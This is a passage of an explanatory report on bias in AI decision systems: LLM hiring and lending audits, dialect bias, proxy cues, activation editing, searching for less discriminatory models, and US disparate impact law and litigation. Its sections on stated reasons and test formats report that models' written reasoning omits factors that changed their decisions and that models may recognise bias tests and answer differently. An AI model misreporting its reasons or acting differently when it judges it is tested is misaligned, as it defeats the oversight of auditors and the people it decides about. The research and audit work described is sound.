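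A job advertisement can change how a model scores candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models with prompts that explicitly stated candidates' race or gender. Advertisements that used words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white ones. The job titles also changed in the main gender comparison, so the wording may not account for the whole effect.

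### Rating, ranking and forced choices

Experiments that use the same names and models can produce different results if one asks for ratings and another asks for rankings. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, requests with Black-coded names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White-coded names. When the models ranked several requests side by side, this advantage disappeared, and requests with Asian-coded names ranked 0.067 places below those with White-coded names.

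Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the people making the requests. When the requests differed only in names suggesting different races, the typical model always divided the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have responded to the first kind of prompt as a test of bias, and that such tests understate disparities in ordinary use.

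There are simpler explanations for the increase. A model should give equal shares in response to identical requests, whether or not the prompt looks like a test. Lukk also averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random variation tends to raise that average. Amounts vary more when the situations differ, so the average would probably rise somewhat even without more bias.

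In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had models rank candidates whose applications were identical except for a name suggesting a different race or, as a control, an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models declared a tie every time in both cases, so the ties were not specific to race. But when the researchers asked what the requests were for, the models usually described both kinds as tests of bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ties came from the identical content or from the models recognizing a test.

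Vohra and Ravikiran audited five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose 36 comparisons between racial groups before collecting the data, and none was significant after correction. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between racial groups was 0.2 percentage points. Being first on a list gained a candidate 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race on rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that order mattered more.

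A result like this is informative only if the audit could have found a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. With extra data on hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had found, but they could not rule one out for lending or triage. The audit is good evidence that these models don't respond strongly to names in such tasks, but it used only 12 basic profiles in each field and did not test cues other than names.

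Forbidding ties can create a disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to choose between résumés with equivalent qualifications. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared. Models forced to choose between equal candidates had to rely on something irrelevant, and they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Auditors should therefore test a model in the format the employer uses, because the same model may produce a disparity only when ties are forbidden.

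### Clues that remain without a name

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening, so some researchers have tested whether the remaining details reveal ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups, such as volunteering at a mosque for Malay candidates. The 18 models they tested identified ethnicity from these details with scores from 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. One model's score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 after Tan and colleagues had removed all these details, ending with languages.

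Deleting the list of languages from a résumé does not reliably hide a candidate's ethnicity, because languages and hobbies are redundant encodings of it. Chen and Xiao tested models on Australian résumés that all listed only English. The models still identified the candidate's background 76% of the time from the descriptions of community work and interests. Their accuracy was 100% when the clues were obvious and ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

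It is less clear whether these clues affect decisions. Tan and colleagues found that the models favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found score differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, which indicates almost no proxy use even though their résumés had proxy capacity. Most of their models shortlisted every candidate, so those models could not show a disparity in shortlisting.

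In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. They then created two versions of each application, with and without the feature. In one test, two Gemma models' loan approval rates were 3.5 and 4.8 points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and 3.3 and 4.4 points higher when the application was formal in tone. Both preferences could put immigrants at a disadvantage, and swapping names would not have revealed either one.

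More realistic cues, though, make the results harder to interpret. Résumés that differ in college, language or experience, rather than only in name, may describe people who aren't equally qualified, so a gap in how the model rates them could reflect a judgement about skills. The researcher then has to argue that the feature is irrelevant to the job, much as a court would in a disparate impact case.

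### Dialect

African American English has its own consistent grammar, such as the use of "be" for habitual actions in "they be feelin too real". Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects by playing listeners recordings of the same content in two dialects and asking about the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to text. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, passages in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

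In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, language models associated passages in African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes researchers had recorded among Americans since the 1930s. The models also matched the writers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive answers. The contrast was greatest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that the models were not simply penalising all non-standard language.

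Later models also treat names and dialect differently. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both. All 19 judged people with Black-coded names hireable more often than people with White-coded names, by an average of 3 percentage points. All 19 also judged writers hireable less often when the same message was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models favoured Black applicants.

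Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. This explanation fits the results but remains untested. The training data and the reward models, which score a model's answers during training, may be another cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that African American English makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major datasets, and that reward models often give text in the dialect lower scores.

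*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) tested fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as a way to make models give the same judgement whichever dialect a tweet was in. Fine-tuning reduced the average disparity for some traits when the models judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not consistently hold when they compared two tweets directly.

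The dialect gap is about ten times as large as the name gap in Törnberg's study, but it is easier for an employer to defend. A name cannot affect how well someone does a job, whereas an employer might argue that a job requires formal written English. That argument would not work for a cook or a driver, and Törnberg's prompts did not ask about jobs where writing mattered. The hireability result is based on only 15 pairs of texts, so its exact size is uncertain, though its direction was the same in every model.

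### Stated reasons

Many models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer. If this text mentioned race whenever race affected the decision, an employer could monitor it and a claimant could use it as evidence. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning in conditions where models had shown a significant racial or gender gap. Using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, they found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender changed, and found that none of its explanations acknowledged this influence.

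Arcuschin and colleagues turned this into a general test. They call a feature an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

- Adding the feature changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, by McNemar's test.
- Among the cases where the decision changed, the model cites the feature as a factor in no more than 30%.

All seven models tested showed such biases across hiring, loans and university admissions, with effects of 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed.

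Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to reduce its unverbalised biases. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of them in loan decisions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in those by a similar model without this training. Their method can miss some biases, since it detected 85% of the cases when they instructed a model to discriminate secretly.

Unlike the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' race. Sometimes it counted race in an applicant's favour, and sometimes it noted race and called it irrelevant. Whether a model mentions race is therefore weak evidence of whether race affected its decision, which can only be settled by comparing the decisions.

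### Editing race and gender inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that varies with race or gender and neutralised it while the model was screening résumés. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about people of two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
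2. Subtract one average from the other. After rescaling, the result is a direction u of length 1, along which the groups differ.
3. Find each group's average position along u, and let b be the midpoint between them.
4. During screening, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The last step sets every activation's position along u to the midpoint between the two groups' average positions and leaves the components perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if activations had two numbers, u were (1, 0), and the groups' average positions were −1 and 5, the midpoint would be 2. The edit would then turn (3, 4) into (2, 4) and (−2, 7) into (2, 7).

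The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them, including on prompts where written warnings against discrimination had failed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. The share of candidates accepted in the simple task changed by at most 1.8 points. Unlike separate thresholds for each group, the edit doesn't require the employer to know any applicant's race. But it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because real applicants from two groups may differ in experience or education, which the edited model still uses.

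In one experiment that bears directly on proxies, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the race direction came from separate texts that did not rely on colleges. College therefore seems to have affected the decisions partly because it indicated race, as neighbourhood does in World 1 of the loan example. An ordinary audit of inputs and outputs could not have shown this, because the colleges may also differ in prestige.

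The evidence is limited because subtracting averages captures every difference between the two sets of texts. If a model associates Black applicants with disadvantage or diversity programmes, the resulting direction may include those associations as well as race, in which case editing it would remove the effects of both.

An edit along one direction can also leave the original information elsewhere in the activations, where later calculations can use it, even when the model's output changes as intended. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested methods for switching the gender that Llama-2-7B's activations represent. A newly trained classifier could recover a person's original gender 78% of the time before any change, and 89% to 99% of the time after three existing methods. A new non-linear method lowered the rate to 63% but also made the person's profession harder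 to recover. These methods push activations towards the other gender instead of a midpoint, so the figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's edit.

If a classifier can recover race from a model's activations, the information is present but may not affect the model's decisions. If changing those activations changes the decisions, the evidence is stronger, because it shows that the model used something closely associated with race. It does not show that the model aimed to favour a group, even on definitions of intention that can apply to software, because the decisions would also change if the information only shifted the model's estimate of how well a candidate fitted the job.

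## Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer who finds that a classifier disadvantages a group can often train another that predicts about as well but rejects different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this model multiplicity. They treat two models as equally good if their performance on test data differs by less than a small tolerance that depends on how the model is used.

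Equally good models can differ because the same number of mistakes can fall on different people. Suppose 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B apply for loans, and 60 of the first group and 50 of the second would repay:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A approved who would repay (of 60) | 56 | 50 |
| Members of A approved who would default (of 40) | 14 | 10 |
| Members of B approved who would repay (of 50) | 34 | 40 |
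| Members of B approved who would default (of 50) | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection ratio | 40/70, or 0.57 | 50/60, or 0.83 |

Each model approves 20 people who default and refuses 20 who would repay, so the lender does equally well with either. Only Model 2 passes the four-fifths rule. However, switching from Model 1 to Model 2 means refusing loans to at least six members of A whom Model 1 would approve and who would have repaid.

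### How small the gap can get

A perfect classifier would approve 60 members of A and 50 of B. Approving equal shares of both groups would require ten mistakes, such as refusing ten members of A who would repay, which would lower accuracy to 95%. So for any model that is right 95% of the time or less, some way of choosing among these 200 people is at least as accurate and approves both groups at the same rate.

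Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version. They measure a classifier's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on wrong approvals. If A has the higher base rate, an equally useful classifier with no gap exists exactly when

U ≤ 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, p_A and p_B are their base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default. When λ is 1, the limit in the example is 0.91, but both models score only 0.60. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a company can rarely defend a disparity by arguing that no better alternative could exist.

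The theorem assumes that someone already knows who will repay, but a real model has to predict this from features. The bank that knows only each applicant's neighbourhood can approve applicants from the north, those from the south, everyone or nobody, and only the first option makes a profit. It therefore gains little from multiplicity until it collects more data.

### Methods of searching

Developers have several ways to look for a model with a smaller gap:

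- They can drop features, or alter them as Sharma proposes, and refit the model.
- They can reweight the training records. In World 1 of the loan example, members of B who repaid make up 35% of the records, but would make up 40% if group and repayment were unrelated. Counting each of them 40/35, or 1.14, times corrects for this.
- They can add a fairness penalty to the sum that training minimises, such as k × (average score in A − average score in B)². A larger k makes the model give up more accuracy for a smaller gap.
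- In adversarial training, they fit a second model that tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and penalise the first model whenever the guesses are good.
- They can train many models in the ordinary way and compare them.

The last method works because training involves chance. The result can depend on which records go into the training sample, the order in which the procedure reads them, and the random numbers it starts from. Laufer and colleagues tested a simple version:

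1. Divide the data into training, evaluation and test sets.
2. Draw a random sample from the training set, allowing repeats, and fit a model to it. Do this 100 times.
3. Measure the gap in selection rates for each model on the evaluation set.
4. Choose the model with the smallest gap.
5. Measure that model's gap and performance again on the test set.

A company would discard any model that falls below its accuracy requirement. Among the remaining models, the one with the smallest gap between groups usually ranks first partly by chance. Its gap may be small partly because of the particular people in the evaluation set, and that part of its advantage will disappear when the company uses the model on new applicants.

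On the Adult census data, some of the gain carried over to new people. Compared with the average candidate model, the chosen one had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller for decision trees, 1.7 points smaller for logistic regression, and up to 1 point smaller for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The chosen random forests were slightly more useful than average, while the chosen logistic regressions were slightly less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no reduction was statistically significant. Retraining alone therefore seems to reduce the gap only modestly.

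Searching for a less discriminatory model is also fairly cheap. Some lenders' advisers have complained that the search has no set limit, since one more model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when the expected benefit of another model no longer covers its cost. If training a model costs $100 and the company values each percentage-point reduction in the gap between groups at $10,000, it should stop once the next model is likely to gain less than 0.01 points. The company can't know the expected gain, but their method calculates an upper bound on it from the models trained so far. On public credit and housing data, the gain per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The bound applies only to repeating the same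 training procedure, so new features or a different target could still produce a much better model.

Finding the model with the smallest gap is harder. Laufer and colleagues proved that even with full information about the population, deciding whether a less discriminatory classifier exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But a company with that information can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the smallest gap. For linear models, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) had already used mixed-integer programming to search directly for the smallest gap on a fixed dataset, while limiting both false positives and false negatives. The result holds for the people in that dataset but may not carry over to anyone else.

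### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory alternative before using a model with a disparate impact. Under Title VII, the claimant normally has to produce that alternative, but a rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or expertise to build one. Developers already try many features and settings to improve accuracy, so comparing selection rates at the same time adds little work. Black and colleagues also think it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if the company could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would therefore make the search part of the employer's justification at the second step of a claim.

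Their main practical example is Upstart, the lending company that employs Sharma. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's features and varied its training settings. It accepted any alternative whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's, and found several with smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt this approach, arguing that it would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy. The search had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

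The episode supports the claim that alternatives exist, but it also exposes the proposal's weak point, the meaning of "equally accurate". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the original, some use the original's confidence interval, and some only check whether the alternative beats an earlier version of their system. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, losing two percentage points of accuracy means 200 more mistakes. But a court that allows no loss of accuracy may let a company keep a large disparity to avoid a loss too small to measure reliably.

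Claimants could exploit a loose standard too. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and every new applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, yet no lender could use it. A complex neural network can do much the same, less obviously, by memorising its training data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how well an alternative could reasonably have been expected to perform on new people, and to be wary if it is far more complex than the company's model. They would use only data available before deployment to decide whether the company did wrong, though later data would be better for choosing a replacement.

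Chien and colleagues say the lack of efficient search methods was another obstacle in the enforcement actions they reviewed. In one, homeowners suing the insurer State Farm asked whether an equally valid way of processing claims would have treated Black customers better, a question that is hard to answer from outside the company.

### What a smaller disparity costs in accuracy

A fairness constraint cannot make the most accurate possible classifier more accurate. Most classifiers are well below that limit, so adding the constraint may not reduce their accuracy in practice. Hays and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rodolfa and others as evidence that companies can sometimes reduce a disparity "for free".

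Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take a stronger position, but their results are mixed. They fitted a standard model and a model constrained towards demographic parity, and checked both against records of reoffending in the COMPAS data. Accuracy, calculated from their counts, was lower in the constrained model, falling from 73% to 59% for Black defendants and from 76% to 72% for other defendants. The constrained model narrowed the gap between the groups by classing 98% of Black defendants and 99% of others as low risk, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between people. Its 59% accuracy for Black defendants was only one percentage point higher than if it had predicted that none of them would reoffend.

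Their model constrained towards equalised odds did better. Accuracy fell by less than a point for Black defendants, from 74.6% to 74.2%, and by one point for others. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between the groups in the share classed as low risk shrank from 17 points to 5. Among people who did, it shrank only from 26 points to 21, so the model was still far from satisfying equalised odds. (The paper also reports larger losses of accuracy, including a fall from 76% to 53% for Black defendants under demographic parity, but on data that contained COMPAS scores and no record of reoffending.)

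Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that, because arrests are a distorted measure of crime, a model that matches arrest records less closely may match actual offending more closely. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users. In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues more generally that accuracy is always relative to a target somebody chose, so there can be no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

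Biased arrests are a good reason not to treat every fall in measured accuracy as a real loss. Showing that accuracy has improved would require a better record of the true outcome, like the health data Obermeyer and colleagues had. The bias might justify moving some Black defendants into the low-risk class, but it can hardly justify moving nearly everyone there.

An earlier mortgage study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote has a similar problem. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. But the model predicted whether lenders had approved an application, so "accuracy" meant agreement with past lenders, and a model that corrected their bias would have to disagree with them. We can't tell from the study how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

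### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Several search methods use the protected attribute in training but do not give it to the finished model. Computing a fairness penalty, for instance, requires each past applicant's group, but not a new applicant's. Developers hope this avoids disparate treatment, although cases such as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limit race-conscious correction. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a model can still treat people differently by group, using features irrelevant to the decision.

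In one simulation, an employer had hired purely on work experience, of which men had more on average. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. A model trained without a fairness constraint ignored hair length. When the model was required to produce similar hiring rates for men and women, it gave weight to hair length, because favouring long hair raised the number of women hired.

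Suppose the original rule hires anyone with at least ten years' experience, and the new one gives one point per year of experience and half a point per inch of hair, and requires 14 points. The new rule rejects a woman with ten years' experience and four inches of hair, who scores 12, and hires a man with eight years and twelve inches, who scores 14. The correction narrows the gap between the sexes by penalising women who don't look typical.

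Lipton and colleagues also proved that for any given pair of selection rates, such a model can never be more accurate than one that uses group membership openly and sets a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds select the strongest candidates within each group, whereas the hair-length rule passes over some of them. If the other features reveal group membership perfectly, a sufficiently flexible model will reproduce the separate thresholds. Developers have an incentive to add features that predict only sex, since these make the constraint easier to meet.

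The problem is probably milder when a company trains models without group data and uses the data only to compare them, because training then does not reward a model for detecting sex. A developer can still pick a model that happens to rely on something like hair length, so it is worth checking which features produced the improvement.

### What a rejected model reveals about intent

A search leaves a record of what the developer knew. If a lender has tested both models in the first table and keeps Model 1, it can't explain the choice by profit or accuracy. It may have another reason, such as the cost of switching or Model 1 being easier to explain to customers, which a court can ask for and examine. Black and colleagues suggest that the rejected model could be evidence that the company knew of a less harmful way to achieve its purpose. Such evidence matters in a disparate impact claim because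 Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" a suitable alternative.

Keeping Model 1 is weaker evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Under *Feeney*, a lender that keeps it out of inertia has acted in spite of the disparity, not because of it. But the inference of a discriminatory purpose grows stronger as fewer innocent explanations remain, and a choice between two tested models is much easier to question than the weights inside one of them.

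In the experiments on the Adult data, random forests chosen from 100 candidates had the smallest gap on new people only 30% to 37% of the time. An honest developer will therefore often have rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for this. It is fairer to judge developers by whether the rejected model looked clearly better when they made the choice. That standard can't be applied to a developer who never compared selection rates, so Black and colleagues would also count the failure to search against the company.

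## What courts and regulators accept in place of proof of intent

A record of unequal results helps a claimant only if the law behind the claim accepts effects in place of intent. American law does so in some fields and not in others:

| Law | Covers | Basis for claims about effects | Who can bring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The statute itself, since 1991 | Workers, applicants and the government |
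| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | Supreme Court decision, 2005 | Workers; courts disagree about applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Supreme Court decision, 2015 | Anyone harmed, and the government |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All lending | Agency rule, changed in 2026 | Disputed |
| Title VI | Bodies that receive federal money | Agency rules | Federal agencies only |
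| Equal protection clause | Government bodies | None | Nobody |

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a Dallas non-profit complained that Texas steered tax credits for low-income housing towards Black neighbourhoods. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas that were less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended effects, but that a claimant must trace the disparity to a specific policy. The non-profit could not do this when the case returned to the trial court, and lost. A classifier may be easier to identify as the policy behind a disparity, because one model scores every applicant.

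Under *Smith v. City of Jackson*, age discrimination claimants have less protection than claimants under Title VII. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative was available. Finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory model therefore matters less legally in an age case than in a race case.

### When correcting a disparity counts as discrimination

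An employer that acts to correct a disparity can be sued by the people its action disadvantages. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) passed, a selection ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

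In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The city had discarded the test results because of race, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Results that fail the four-fifths rule are not enough on their own, because the employer also needs strong evidence that the test was unrelated to the job or that the employer had turned down an equally valid test with a smaller disparity.

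*Ricci* leaves developers some room, because the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test, before anyone has taken it. Choosing between two models before either has scored a real applicant looks more like designing a test than like discarding its results. Banks and colleagues note that the ruling can be read narrowly, since many of the firefighters had studied for months before the city discarded the results. But they think a court could also apply it to an employer who retrains a screening model with reweighted data, or adopts a less accurate one, to narrow a racial gap. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argues that correcting a model with race in mind does not classify anyone by race.

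*Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), a voting case, makes the narrow reading less secure. In 1980 four justices read Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act as requiring a discriminatory purpose, and two years later Congress rewrote it so that discriminatory results would suffice. After lower courts found that Louisiana's map, with one majority-Black congressional district, probably diluted the Black vote, the state added a second such district. In *Callais* the Supreme Court held that the alleged dilution did not justify the new district, and it told courts to concentrate on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan, dissenting, said this converted an effects test into a purpose test.

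*Callais* does not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. Banks and colleagues argue that its reasoning could extend to other laws, because Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction ever to consider racial effects. Justice Scalia had predicted a "war" between disparate impact law and equal protection in his *Ricci* concurrence. Some justices would go further than *Callais*. In a 2024 dissent, Justice Alito argued that even a race-neutral admissions policy may be intentional discrimination if a school adopts it to change its racial make-up. On that view, a developer who drops a feature to admit more Black applicants has the kind of purpose that *Feeney* forbids, but one who never checks for racial effects does not.

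### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched American suit over a hiring classifier is still far from trial. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been turned down for all of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

Workday argued that it is not an employer because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin (2024) rejected this argument at the first stage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The employment statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed part of their hiring to its software. If the statutes did not cover agents, an employer could avoid liability by delegating its decisions.

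Lin distinguished what software can detect from what its maker intends. She accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have detected Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and a graduation year of 1995. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, and under the appeals court's precedents it is not enough that a defendant was "merely aware" of them, which is the same distinction as in *Feeney*. Lin left Mobley free to ask to revive these claims if Workday's documents revealed an intent to discriminate, and she let the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows what a claimant has to allege but does not establish what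 the software did.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. It was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin rejected this objection in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), because the central question, whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40, has the same answer for all the applicants. Workday also speculated that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin held that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

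Automation helps claimants sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion, each for their own reasons. The Court added that a biased test given to every applicant would be different. A classifier resembles such a test if the claimants can show that it scored everyone.

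Four rulings in 2026 shaped the evidence and the claims:

- In March, as HR Dive reports, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. She refused in July to let Workday appeal at once, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- In May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret.
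- In June Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.
- The June ruling also let one claimant allege that the tools use medical leave, or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", as proxies for disability.

According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, attorney-client privilege covered the data from Workday's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of such testing. A company that follows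 this advice may be able to compare models, keep the one with the larger disparity, and never show a court the comparison.

Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers who had received subpoenas were telling the claimants to ask Workday. But she ordered Workday to hand over the government reports it files on its own workforce. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the reports are relevant to whether it knew of a disparity.

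Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings, from November 10, 2026, which show the gap in the data. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Workday wants Judge Lin to break it up and to refuse to certify the claimants' proposed separate classes for race, sex, age and disability. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the great majority of those who joined. The three disputed features come from two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday adds that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

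If Workday is right about the expert, the claimants have not yet calculated a selection ratio for age, more than three years after Mobley sued. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker because most applications fail at any employer. It is that the claimants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If employers without the feature rejected 95% of both younger and older applicants, while those with it rejected 95% of younger applicants and 98% of older ones, almost every applicant would describe the same experience at both kinds of employer. Yet the selection ratio where the feature is on would be 0.40 (2% divided by 5%). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

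In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's fraud-screening software subjects their claims to more paperwork and delay. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed part of the case but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in August 2025, a Black applicant rejected for about 150 jobs alleges that screening software used his zip code, schools and work history as proxies for race. He claims both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. No court has yet ruled on whether the classifiers in *Huskey*, *Harper* or *Mobley* were unlawful.

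### The federal retreat

While these suits proceed, the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He also told officials to review pending cases and to explore whether federal law could override state protections.

Several federal agencies have eliminated or pared back their use of disparate impact. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department's repeal took effect the day it appeared, without public comment. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's rule as final. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) covers the Transportation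 Department's announcement of its repeal, and Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) covers the Federal Trade Commission's narrower use of the standard.

| Agency | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules | Final, December 2025 |
| Education | Did the same | Final, July 2026 |
| Health | Did the same | Final, 2026 |
| Transportation | Rescinding the disparate impact part of its civil rights rules | Announced June 2026 |
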